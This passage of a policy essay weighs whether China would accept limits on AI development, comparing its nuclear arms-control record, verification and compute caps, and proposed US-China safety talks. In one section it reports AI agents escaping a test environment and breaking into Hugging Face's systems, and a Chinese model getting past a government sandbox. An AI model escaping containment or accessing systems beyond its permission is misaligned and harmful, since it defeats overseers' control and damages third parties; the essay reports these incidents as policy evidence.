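A Chinese official who knows that story has reason to wonder whether Americans who ask for inspections want China to agree. But the same talks produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences for thirty years until the United States withdrew. Kissinger supported that treaty even though he treated arms control as a contest and the treaty limited his own country.

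The PLA strategists McGuire describes draw their more important lesson from the end of the Cold War, believing that concessions in arms control weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. On the podcast, McGuire said that the Chinese see arms control as something Americans "did to the Soviet Union to get them to lose the Cold War". Wu's history records several concessions that could support this reading. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting that British and French missiles count in the talks on medium-range weapons, and he later agreed to destroy all Soviet missiles of that class. He also offered to halve strategic weapons. American negotiators thought even this would leave the Soviet Union ahead, because it had started with more warheads. The eventual deal set equal limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles, so the Soviet Union gave up more than the United States.

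Wu, however, credits the agreements with keeping the world broadly stable. He thinks Chinese participation in some form of arms control "may be inevitable", so China should study how the superpowers did it. He agrees with McGuire that the Cuban crisis and several false alarms made those agreements possible. But if a Chinese scholar can learn this from a crisis between other countries, it is less obvious that China needs a crisis of its own before it accepts limits.

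Wu's chronology also weakens the claim that a crisis leads to limits. He describes 1945 to 1972 as an unconstrained arms race, because neither the 1963 test ban nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty substantively restricted what the two superpowers could build. They set up a hotline within a year of the Cuban crisis, but took almost ten years to agree on missile limits. If AI followed the same pattern, a frightening accident might quickly lead to an emergency hotline, but a cap on training might come only much later.

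Wu is an academic who has said clearly that he is not satisfied with official policy. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu, 2025) describes a Chinese tradition, shaped by long experience as the weaker nuclear power, of putting military capability ahead of reassuring rivals and maintaining a high level of secrecy. Wu thinks China's growing arsenal is straining that tradition. In a Lawfare article that September, he argued that China's approach should evolve and that the United States could help. The government's arms control white paper, published soon afterwards, gave little sign of such a change. An analysis published by the University of Technology Sydney (2025) found that Beijing was mainly interested in putting its deterrence relationship with the United States on an equal footing.

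### The unequal treaties and the fear of lock-in

China worries about being locked into the current military balance partly because it has been rising. In *Will Trump's Arms Control Dreams for China Come True?* (The Diplomat, June 2020), Robert Farley explained that China's military position had improved steadily since the 1990s, so an agreement that fixed the balance at any given moment would leave China worse off than waiting. The same reasoning applies to AI as long as Beijing expects to catch up.

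Farley thought the domestic obstacles might matter even more. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, Western powers forced China to sign what Chinese people call the "unequal treaties", under which it opened its ports, gave up territory including Hong Kong, and exempted foreigners from Chinese law. A treaty that formally ranked China below the United States would revive memories of those treaties. Farley also pointed out that Chinese diplomats had little practice at this kind of negotiation, which demands detailed knowledge of weapons and close trust between soldiers, officials and industry. The work can also be dangerous, as it was for Japanese negotiators who received death threats between the world wars for making concessions to Western governments.

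Tong Zhao applied the argument to AI in The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026). He said that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country, and that the unequal treaties have left officials wary of deals that might slow China's development or lock it into second-tier status. The article also reports suspicion in China that American companies talk about safety to control how the technology develops, and fear that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese secrets.

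A freeze would slow China down and lock it into second place, whereas a ceiling set above the best current models would let Chinese companies catch up before it stopped them too. Historical memory gives China a strong reason to reject the freeze but a weaker reason to reject the ceiling, and Farley himself could imagine China accepting limits if the United States and Russia accepted reciprocal ones. McGuire's prediction that China will reject limits that prevent it from closing the gap is also weaker for the ceiling than he suggests, because the ceiling would help China close the gap.

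### Dodge and Hochberg's case for expecting evasion

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg say that China has a "strong preference" for AI arms control. They think it wants a limit that would hold back the leader while China catches up, because it is behind in both large general-purpose models and the hardware that runs them. They say China also intends to cheat. American law would make American companies obey a treaty, they argue, while the Communist Party could make sure that Chinese companies did not.

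Their precedents are Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They add that arms control can leave the honest side worse informed, because it stops studying the restricted weapons while the side that cheats keeps learning about them. They write that China will join a framework only if its leaders believe it gives them an advantage. Chinese analysts say much the same about the United States. Hiim and Trøan quote one who argued in the PLA's newspaper that Washington keeps the treaties that serve its interests and abandons the rest.

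The evidence that China wants AI arms control is weaker than the phrase "strong preference" suggests. Dodge and Hochberg rely mainly on the action plan that China published in July 2025 and on its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. They describe the contents as international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, none of which limits anyone's AI. The plan is better evidence that China wants technology and a say in the rules. The Economist provides more direct evidence, reporting that Chinese diplomats have floated the idea of "pausing" AI development. But it also quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, who thinks China's professed concern about AI safety is a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad". If he is right, China might propose a pause it doesn't want, and there would then be no agreement for it to break.

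Dodge and Hochberg are more convincing when they explain why cheating would be hard to catch. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count. Unlike a missile, one model can draft a legal document in the morning, write phishing emails at noon and help design proteins in the evening, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. Countries compete in computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg say that none of these is easy to inspect or cap. (They acknowledge that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of their paper.) Companies also treat their models as trade secrets, which gives them a reason to keep inspectors out.

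Dodge and Hochberg support the argument with cases in which China got around existing controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025, alleging that they misled suppliers about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of public tender documents found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg reason that if the United States can't keep track of its own exports, it could hardly enforce a treaty inside China.

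The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* reaches a similar conclusion and advises talking but not signing anything. It argues that AI has no equivalent of the battleship tonnage that negotiators could limit in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what the model can do.

The detailed proposals for AI limits, however, mostly cap training compute instead, which can be calculated from the computing time that Dodge and Hochberg list. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. A run of 10^24 FLOP, at the bottom of the range of proposed bans, would take about 700,000 chip-hours, or a thousand such chips running for a month. A run of 10^27 FLOP, at the top of the range, would take a million chips for a month and more than a gigawatt of electricity. Smugglers could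 plausibly supply a thousand chips, and a government could hide them in an ordinary building. Hiding a million would be much harder. The objection is therefore strongest against the strictest caps, which would also be the most worth evading.

Compute is still an imperfect measure of capability. In his summer interview, McGuire described how Chinese companies query American models hundreds of thousands or millions of times and train their own models on the answers. This technique, called distillation, lets them skip part of the expensive training process. A Chinese model could therefore stay under a compute cap and still be more capable than the cap's designers expected.

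The historical precedents support a narrower conclusion than Dodge and Hochberg draw. They acknowledge that other governments knew about Germany's violations of Versailles and lacked the will to respond, so better inspection would not have solved the problem. Nor would it have solved the problem in R Street's example of the Washington Naval Treaty. Japan withdrew openly in 1934, leaving the remaining members with navies planned around limits it no longer accepted. The treaty had allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, so the episode also shows that a rising power may leave an agreement that locks it into second place. R Street's other example, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, did involve hidden cheating, but under a convention that had no inspectors.

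Dodge and Hochberg prefer to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent without asking for its agreement. They concede that these controls leak badly. A reasonable defence of their position is that a leaky export control still slows China, whereas a leaky treaty might slow only the United States. But stricter export controls would require Washington to find out where chips are and who is using them. Getting good at this would also make an agency better at checking a treaty, so the case for the controls undermines the claim that verification is impossible.

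### Refusal, signature and contrary evidence

The two arguments make different predictions about how China would answer an American offer:

| China's answer | McGuire | Dodge and Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a limit that would keep it behind | Supports his argument | Counts against theirs |
| Signs such a limit, with weak checks | Counts against his main prediction | Supports theirs |
| Signs such a limit, accepts intrusive checks and complies | Counts against his argument | Counts against theirs |

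People who argue both that China will refuse and that it will cheat if it signs have ruled out only the last row. McGuire partly does this, since he expects a refusal but adds that China would be unlikely to keep its word. A signature alone would therefore not persuade him that he was wrong.

The nuclear episode fits McGuire's view better than Dodge and Hochberg's. China was far behind in nuclear weapons in 2019, and a government in that position that expected to cheat while its rivals complied should have been eager to negotiate a cap. Instead, China declined before seeing any terms. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly reply that Billingslea wanted stricter inspections than New START's, covering even stored warheads, which would have made cheating risky. But that reply implies that China's enthusiasm for limits should fall as the checks get stronger, and their claim of a "strong preference"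 omits that qualification.

McGuire argues in his article that an effective agreement is "unattainable" as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear American reprisals. He would have been wrong about both China's motives and its reliability if it accepted a meaningful limit on closing the gap while still only months behind, and inspectors could show that it was complying. His account of the Cuban crisis can also be tested. If a serious AI disaster frightened both governments and China still put catching up first, the lack of such a crisis could no longer explain its refusals.

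It is harder to say what evidence Dodge and Hochberg would accept against their view. They believe that nobody can verify an AI agreement, so they could not tell honest compliance from successful cheating. They could explain a refusal by saying that the offer gave China no advantage, but they could not easily explain China turning down an offer that plainly did. If the United States proposed a pause that would stop its own leading companies and rely on each government's word for compliance, then by Dodge and Hochberg's reasoning China should sign at once. A refusal would be strong evidence that they had misjudged what China wants.

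## The view that China refused the terms, not limits as such

The United States never offered a nuclear deal that plainly favoured China, so nobody knows how Beijing would have answered one. Several Chinese scholars and Western arms control specialists think a better offer might have succeeded. In their view, China rejected the particular limits Washington seemed to have in mind and might have considered others.

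Chinese officials also talked as if the terms were the problem. In October 2020 Fu Cong said China would discuss subjects including strategic stability, risk reduction, no-first-use and missile defence with the United States, provided the talks rested on "equality and mutual respect" (*Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant*, Chinese Foreign Ministry English transcript, 2020).

In March 2020 a Hamburg research institute published *Trilateral Arms Control?* by Kühn, Arbatov and colleagues (2020), with one chapter each from an American, a Russian and a Chinese specialist. None of them thought a trilateral agreement impossible, and all agreed that it could not limit China alone.

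### Terms that specialists thought China could accept

Li Bin's condition was that a treaty count total arsenals. He told the Arms Control Association that this would show the commitment to disarmament that China expects of the two largest powers. Wu (2019) likewise wanted further American and Russian cuts to cover every type of warhead, including those in storage. Such a rule would have exposed China's reserves as well as the large American and Russian ones. Li was therefore suggesting a treaty that would be stricter for China than New START.

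In *What's in it for China?*, Perkovich (2019), an American nuclear specialist, recounts a telephone call with an unnamed nuclear expert in Beijing. The expert took the American forecast that China's stockpile would double within a decade to mean as many as 600 warheads. He thought China should join the talks and ask the United States and Russia to cut their totals to 600, in return for a promise not to build up to that number itself. Perkovich said neither country would seriously consider it. The expert laughed and asked what the United States would offer instead. Perkovich wrote that he "had nothing" to suggest, although he had put the same question to administration officials.

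The expert did not expect China's leaders to take his advice, because they feared that one concession would bring more American demands. The evidence for a missed deal has this problem in general, since it comes largely from scholars who wanted China to engage and knew that their government was less keen.

In *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China* (January 2020), the Carnegie analyst Tong Zhao advised Washington to bring concrete proposals for managing the competition between the two countries. In *View From Beijing* (September 2020), published after Billingslea had threatened to spend China "into oblivion", Zhao warned that such threats would not work on a government that expected to win a long contest. He recommended that Washington quietly offer to limit weapons in which the United States was ahead, such as air- and sea-launched missiles and systems in space.

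Zhao also wanted Washington to accept mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither country could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. American missile defences are China's main reason to doubt this. He proposed a joint study of whether the United States could build defences that would stop North Korean missiles but not Chinese ones.

His chapter for Kühn and colleagues describes four designs that he thought China could regard as balanced. The least ambitious would freeze ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres in the Asia-Pacific, whether nuclear or conventional. China had at least 1,250 of these and the United States had none, so the freeze would have preserved a Chinese lead. A second design would set an equal ceiling on the combined number of ground- and air-launched missiles of that range. This would also limit an area of American strength,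 since the United States would soon have at least 2,000 air-launched ones.

The third design would count launchers. New START already covered launchers for intercontinental missiles, launch tubes on submarines, and heavy bombers. Zhao would have added launchers for shorter-range ground-based ballistic missiles, which only China had. This gave totals of 668 for the United States, 513 for Russia and 662 for China, including 24 tubes on two submarines not yet in service. All three countries could therefore have accepted the same ceiling without scrapping any launchers, and China would not have looked like a junior partner.

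The proposal is ingenious, but equal numbers of launchers would not mean equal numbers of warheads, because some missiles carry several. A ceiling near 670 would also have left China little room for the roughly 300 missile silos it was building by 2021. If Chinese leaders had already decided to build those silos, they had a reason to turn down even this offer.

Zhao expected China to like the fourth design best. It would put missile defence interceptors under the same ceiling as missiles, so a country at the limit would have to give up one missile for perhaps every four interceptors it added. Trump had already ruled out limits on missile defence.

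Verification was an even bigger obstacle. Zhao's ceilings would have begun as political promises, with inspections left for later. He reported that many in China feared the United States and Russia would secretly keep developing whatever a treaty banned, leaving China as the only country that obeyed it. Dodge and Hochberg make the same argument with the countries swapped. Wu said that inspections like those in the US-Russian treaties would undermine China's deterrent, which relies on hiding and moving its missiles, and that the three countries would need new methods. But he attributed some of China's secrecy to political and cultural traditions and thought China could reveal much more without endangering itself. This contradicts Fu's claim that China had to conceal its numbers to protect a small force.

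Billingslea wanted inspections stricter than New START's, so the terms these scholars thought China might accept fell well short of what Washington would have signed. The problem outlasted Trump's first term. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, point out that China belongs to more than a dozen multilateral arms control and related regimes, and conclude that it does not oppose arms control as such. But they also call verifiable limits on its nuclear systems "a no-go for China". If China objects to verifiable nuclear limits of any design, there is little practical difference between refusing the terms and refusing limits.

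### Three limits applied to the 2020 arsenals

The design of a limit can matter more to China than the size of the cuts. The table applies three possible limits to SIPRI's stockpile figures for January 2020, which exclude retired warheads. The 1,550 ceiling comes from New START, but the table applies it to whole stockpiles, as Li Bin would have wanted.

| | United States | Russia | China | US warheads for each Chinese one | China's room to build |
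|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 3,800 | 4,315 | 320 | 12 | unlimited |
| Freeze | 3,800 | 4,315 | 320 | 12 | none |
| Equal ceiling of 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,550 | 320, rising to 1,550 | 5, falling to 1 | 1,230 more |
| All three cut by half | 1,900 | about 2,160 | 160 | 12 | none, and 160 to scrap |

If both countries cut their arsenals by half, the ratio between them would stay the same, and China would be locked in at a lower number than under a freeze. The cut sounds much more generous than a freeze because the United States would scrap 1,900 warheads and China only 160, shrinking the American lead from 3,480 warheads to 1,740.

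The lower number could matter a great deal to a country worried about a first strike. If a tenth of China's warheads survived an American attack, each on its own long-range missile, China would have 32 left from an arsenal of 320, or 16 from an arsenal of 160. Zhao notes that the United States seems to plan on firing four ground-based interceptors at each incoming missile, so the 44 it had in 2020 could have engaged 11 missiles. If every interception succeeded, 21 warheads would get through from the larger arsenal but only 5 from the smaller one. The survival rate is invented, and proportional cuts would also weaken the American first strike. Still, the example shows why China might reject such cuts even though the United States would give up far more warheads.

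Only the equal ceiling would let China catch up. It would also require the United States to scrap 59 percent of its stockpile and Russia 64 percent, while China could add almost four warheads for each one it had. Kühn and colleagues preferred to avoid ceilings that legalise a large buildup, because the nuclear powers have promised to disarm. A ceiling of 600, close to what Perkovich's contact suggested, would leave China room for only 280 more warheads, but the United States would have to cut its stockpile by 84 percent.

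Washington could have applied the ceiling only to deployed warheads, as New START did, and given up almost nothing. It would have kept its 2,050 stored warheads, and China could have deployed all 320 of its own and built more. This would not have locked China in either, but it would have worked against the administration's aim of stopping China's buildup.

### Was Fu Cong's condition an offer?

In July 2020, Fu promised that China would join talks "the next day" if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. The promise may have been a bargaining position or a way to refuse without consequences.

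Fu gave people good reason to think he was saying no. He predicted at the time that the Americans would not cut to China's level, and in October he added that it might not happen in his lifetime. He also refused to say what that level was or confirm any estimate of China's arsenal, and he claimed not to know whether China had more warheads than Britain or France. The United States could hardly cut to a number that China kept secret. Outside estimates still left a wide range for the size of the cuts. Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, calculated that the two larger powers would have to cut by 65 to 75 percent if only deployed warheads counted, and by at least 90 percent if all of them did.

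China did not try to bargain over the terms, either. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the State Department said Fu's condition was no obstacle and proposed face-to-face meetings. The Americans were probably trying to cause trouble, but a government that wanted a deal could have accepted and asked for large cuts.

Gregory Kulacki (2019), in *China’s Counterproductive Response on New START*, had recommended something similar the day after China's first refusal. Kulacki, who worked on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, said Xi could have agreed to discuss a treaty that would cut the American arsenal to a level where China could join as an equal. Trump would then have had to either refuse and take the blame, or accept and shrink the arsenal by an order of magnitude. "Either way Xi wins," he wrote. He suspected the invitation was insincere but thought China should have accepted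 anyway, because most people would remember only that it had said no.

Kulacki blamed China for wasting an opportunity, and his argument is awkward for people who blame the American terms. Bad terms are a good reason to reject a treaty, but China rejected a meeting. The best reply is that attending would itself have conceded something. American officials had begun to speak of the "three largest" nuclear powers, which Fu called "a very ridiculous concept" because in his view there were only two large ones. By sitting down as one of three, China would have accepted a category that it was trying to stay out of. Fu also said that China did not aspire to become a superpower, "least of all, in the nuclear field", so the one benefit that Billingslea had offered, great-power status, was by this account worth nothing. (Tong Zhao thought that China's leaders might in fact find it appealing.)

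The condition can also reasonably be read as a bargaining position. Fu's condition predated the Trump administration. China's 2010 defence white paper had already said that other nuclear powers could join negotiations once the two largest had made drastic cuts that were verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. China also did not always ask for parity. In February 2020 Geng Shuang asked only that the United States extend New START and "further cut down" its arsenal, according to The Star's *China stays out of arms talks with US and Russia* (2020), and Washington might have found that demand much easier to meet. Negotiators often begin with a demand that they expect to reduce. Washington never made a counteroffer, so it did not find out whether China would reduce this one.

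In 2020, China's condition seems to have amounted to a refusal, because nobody would meet it. China risked nothing by stating it, and even Tong Zhao, who wanted China to join, saw "no chance" that it would change its views before New START was due to expire in February 2021. But a country that objects to the terms, rather than to limits as such, might still accept easier terms later. If that was China's position, it should have been willing at some point to name a condition that was easier to meet.

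China may have named terms in November 2026. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that China had replied by asking whether he would cut 2,000 of his own. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports the remark and notes that Xi's statement for the meeting left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any arms control. If all 2,000 came from the active stockpile, the United States would keep 1,700 warheads to China's 620, nearly three for each Chinese one. If the 1,342 warheads it has already retired counted toward the 2,000, it would keep 3,042, about five for each. Either outcome would fall far short of the parity that Fu demanded.

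This is thin evidence. Trump was paraphrasing a private conversation, China has not published any such offer, and the summit's joint statement contained no limits. China also had nearly twice as many warheads as in 2020, so it would have given up less by stopping. And Trump called deep cuts "a hard thing for me", so China may again have set a condition that it did not expect anyone to meet. But if his account is roughly accurate, China was willing to discuss halting its buildup while still well behind, which one would not expect from McGuire's reading of Chinese attitudes.

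### What the view predicts for AI

If China's objection was to the terms, it should reject a freeze that holds Chinese AI companies at their present level, and any rules that Americans write and present for signature. It should be willing to consider rules that the two countries write together and that bind American companies first, since those companies have the most computing power. This would follow China's nuclear position that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. Zhao's advice suggests that the United States would also have to limit something in which it leads, and in AI the obvious candidate is its supply of chips.

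In an essay of September 2026, Dario Amodei wanted to slow AI development, but wrote that America's ability to do so depended on its lead over China. He called for tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation to protect that lead. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering". Zhuang (2026) reports in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talked about China, and only touched on the idea of slowing down. Some influential people in China's AI policy community were privately interested in pacing, although the wider community was sceptical. This is roughly what one would expect if China objected mainly to the terms.

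Other Chinese reactions suggest that better terms might not help much. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who thought that both sides of the American debate over slowing AI development wanted to contain China. If Beijing shares this view, it will probably suspect a fair offer too.

Talks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the draft. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association. China could similarly abandon AI talks over export controls.

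The clearest evidence against this view would be a Chinese refusal of a limit that both countries had drafted, that restrained American companies first, and that left Chinese companies room to catch up. Washington has made no such offer, so supporters of this view can still blame the terms for every refusal.

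## The view that nuclear weapons are a poor guide to AI

McGuire, who expects China to refuse, and the scholars who blame the American terms both assume that China's nuclear diplomacy shows how it would treat AI. Other writers doubt that the two cases are alike. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* lists three differences: AI is useful in almost every industry, it needs no scarce material like enriched uranium, and its value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's standing.

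The September 2026 report on pacing from the Center for American Progress (CAP), a Washington think tank, does not compare AI with nuclear weapons, but it makes the fullest case that China has reasons of its own to cooperate on AI. CAP did not expect that month's talks to produce a treaty. It thought the two governments could still discuss pacing seriously without trusting each other, provided both understood how badly they would suffer if humans lost control of frontier AI. It wanted their officials to work towards five results:

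1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. An agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, serious enough to justify slowing down in future.
3. A working group, with a date for its next meeting, to compare how each country uses tests and restrictions.
4. A joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on aligning and controlling AI.
5. A statement from Trump and Xi about the danger of losing control, with a commitment to discuss pacing.

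The first of these five is a risk-reduction measure, and the others commit the two sides to talking or publishing. None of them sets a limit, so China could accept all five without giving up any training runs.

CAP's fourth proposal is very different from nuclear arms control, where negotiators fear being the only side that complies. CAP thinks the United States might benefit from publishing its safety research even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the methods into open-weight models that people download worldwide.

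### Accidents, rivals and terrorists

A warhead normally does nothing until someone fires it. A ceiling on Chinese warheads therefore mostly protects other countries, and China benefits only if they accept ceilings too. An AI model, however, can harm the country that built it. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A month later Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the British AI Security Institute's sandbox, which was meant to isolate it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A government that takes such incidents seriously may want to restrain its own companies whatever its rival does. That motive makes limits easier to accept but a treaty less necessary, since China can regulate its own developers without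 one.

CAP suspects that Chinese leaders believe they have their own labs under control and mainly fear that an American company, which they can't regulate, will rush out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. CAP is guessing at their views, but China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has written something similar. The Straits Times reports that he warned that advanced American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos, might seriously endanger the computer systems on which China's essential services depend. China also had an interest in limiting American warheads, but New START was already doing that without requiring anything of China. No treaty restrains American AI companies, so Beijing might have to offer something in return for limits on them.

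An example with invented numbers shows when that trade would make sense. Suppose each country is deciding whether to rush out a powerful model, and each rushed model has a 3 percent chance of causing an accident in which each country loses 100 units. Each country then loses an average of 3 units per rushed model. If both hold back, there are two fewer rushed models, and each country avoids an average loss of 6 units.

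| Gain from rushing | What each country does without a deal | Does a joint limit benefit both? | Does cheating pay if the other complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Holds back | They don't need one | No |
| 5 | Rushes | Yes, each gives up 5 and avoids 6 | Yes, by 2 |
| 8 | Rushes | No, each gives up 8 and avoids 6 | Yes, by 5 |

CAP's claim that self-interest can replace trust holds for talks but not for the limits that would matter most. In the middle row, both countries want the limit, but each would do even better by breaking it while the other complied, so they would need verification. The example also leaves out the benefit of overtaking a rival, which would make rushing more attractive.

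The example does support one of CAP's suggestions, that American officials open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. If the briefing persuaded both governments that the chance of an accident was 5 percent, a joint limit would save each of them 10, so even countries that stood to gain 8 by rushing would be better off with the limit.

Terrorists and criminals, who are a danger to both governments, can download an open-weight model but not a warhead. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models did. The closest nuclear parallel is the effort to stop the bomb spreading to new countries, in which the existing nuclear powers have a common interest. A similar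 shared interest in AI should make China more willing to agree on tests or release rules. But nearly all Chinese models are open, so strict release rules would fall mainly on Chinese companies.

### Companies, growth and speed

Governments own nuclear arsenals and can promise to cut them, but private companies build frontier AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls AI the first technology of such importance that no government developed or incubated. It also predicts that no "Trinity Moment" comparable to the first atomic test in 1945 will focus minds. Neither the United States nor China has a single agency that both understands the models and has authority over them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but cannot block their release, and its nearest Chinese counterpart is a network of institutes that does no testing of its own.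 These problems would make a limit harder to carry out, but they don't give Beijing a reason to reject one.

Companies can also act before governments agree. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, of which only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with a published safety report. But in the autumn of 2026, Tencent published an 81-page report on a new model, including outside evaluations of extreme risks, and DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Neither company agreed to stop building more capable models.

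The economic difference is much less encouraging for anyone who wants a cap, because China would have saved money by building fewer warheads but might give up growth by training less capable models. *MAD problem*, a 2026 article, reports that Chinese experts tend to see AI as "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon". Even that comparison may understate AI's economic importance, since nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Chen Yixin, the minister who warned about American models, also wrote that China must treat AI as a "strategic industry". Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates the passage and summarises the government's "AI Plus" plan to spread the technology through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. A tight cap on training would conflict with that plan, probably much more than a hold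 on models that help people make biological weapons would.

Warheads are also easier to count than anything in AI. Even if inspectors could measure computing power reliably, they would learn much else in the process. Vaynman and Volpe (2024), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that an arms control agreement must reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing other secrets. This is hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used across much of the economy and the armed forces, a "dead zone" in which they place AI models. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that one data centre may train permitted models, run commercial products and serve the intelligence agencies, so a visit could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. An inspector counting warheads on a missile learns far less about the rest of the economy. China says it has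 to blur the size of its nuclear arsenal, and it would have more to conceal from inspectors in a data centre.

Daley thinks China and the United States might still agree to notify each other before very large training runs. Notification would be easier to accept than a cap because both could keep building. He assumes, however, that neither side expects a short lead to become permanent, since a country in the lead that expected this would not want to give warning.

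The last difference is that AI changes faster. The American lead in warheads has lasted since China's first nuclear test in 1964, while an eight-month lead in AI could disappear or double during a negotiation. A brief AI freeze could therefore keep China behind for less time than a nuclear freeze could, unless the leader used it to stockpile chips. But a limit based on computing power would quickly become outdated as training methods improved.

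China's own attitude may change just as fast. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that since 2017 Chinese policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how the leadership judged the country's technology and economy. A refusal one year may therefore be a poor guide to the next. Being behind may also make the dangers harder to feel. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can "also feel the risks". If officials agree with him, China's position behind the United States weakens the fear that is supposed to make it negotiate.

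### The argument from regime survival

CAP bases its hopes on the Chinese Communist Party's wish to stay in power. Under Xi, the party has gone to great lengths to crush anything it sees as a political threat, including dissent in Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong. A rogue AI that caused chaos in China could also threaten its rule, and the Chinese police would have no power over a developer in California. The party therefore has a reason to ask how the United States controls its labs, even without goodwill towards Americans or concern for humanity. CAP calls this reasoning "a cold-blooded calculation in the service of regime preservation".

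Chinese documents show that the government takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously. The Straits Times traces official warnings about it to a framework that regulators released in September 2024, two years before the American debate over pacing. The framework said that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, says that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement and that people should be alert to whether it could develop beyond their control.

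The party also fears kinds of disorder that have little to do with rogue AI. In the political part of his article, Chen Yixin wrote that "hostile forces" use AI to spread rumours and stir up conflict, which he called "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His remedies included a monitoring platform, stricter security reviews, new laws and more research into chips. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes small surveys in which influential people in Chinese AI policy ranked job losses sixth out of seven AI risks in early 2024 and second in early 2026. Sheehan adds that the public's anxiety also worries the party. The party can respond to both propaganda and unemployment at home, without asking Washington for anything.

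The United States and China both use the phrase "loss of control", but they may disagree about what it means. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established Chinese definition of it. Trump and Xi could both promise to keep AI under human control and mean different things.

Fear of AI has not yet made Beijing want to slow its development. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that China warned of threats to its political, economic and social stability while dismissing American calls for restraint. The standards committee that warned about self-improving AI also called innovation the "first priority".

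The nuclear case suggests why both positions can make sense to the party. A nuclear war would threaten its rule at least as much as a rogue AI, yet China still refused the talks and built more warheads, which it regarded as protection. It could likewise decide that better Chinese AI is its best defence against American AI. The survival argument gives China a good reason to want prompt information about American accidents, but a much less certain reason to accept limits on its own models.

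### The case for technical exchange only

Some who favour cooperation would leave limits on AI out of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the July Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, criticise McGuire for hoping that a dialogue could eventually constrain both countries' AI. They want government experts to meet regularly and compare how they test for a few dangers, namely cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could cripple infrastructure. Neither side would make its precautions conditional on the other's. The talks would exclude export controls, access to American models and pressure on China's open models, because Beijing would see that pressure as an indirect way to hold back its industry.

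Proponents of this view take as their model the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each country already favoured the policy for its own reasons, so the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie commentary from May, likewise rejects a "chips for safety" deal. He would have the two sides start by discussing how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave. He says they should not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger. The first official AI dialogue, held in Geneva in 2024, achieved little because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted.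 Singer thinks the prospects have improved, partly because the Shanghai AI Lab has since tested models for extreme risks and got results that an Anthropic co-founder described as similar to his company's.

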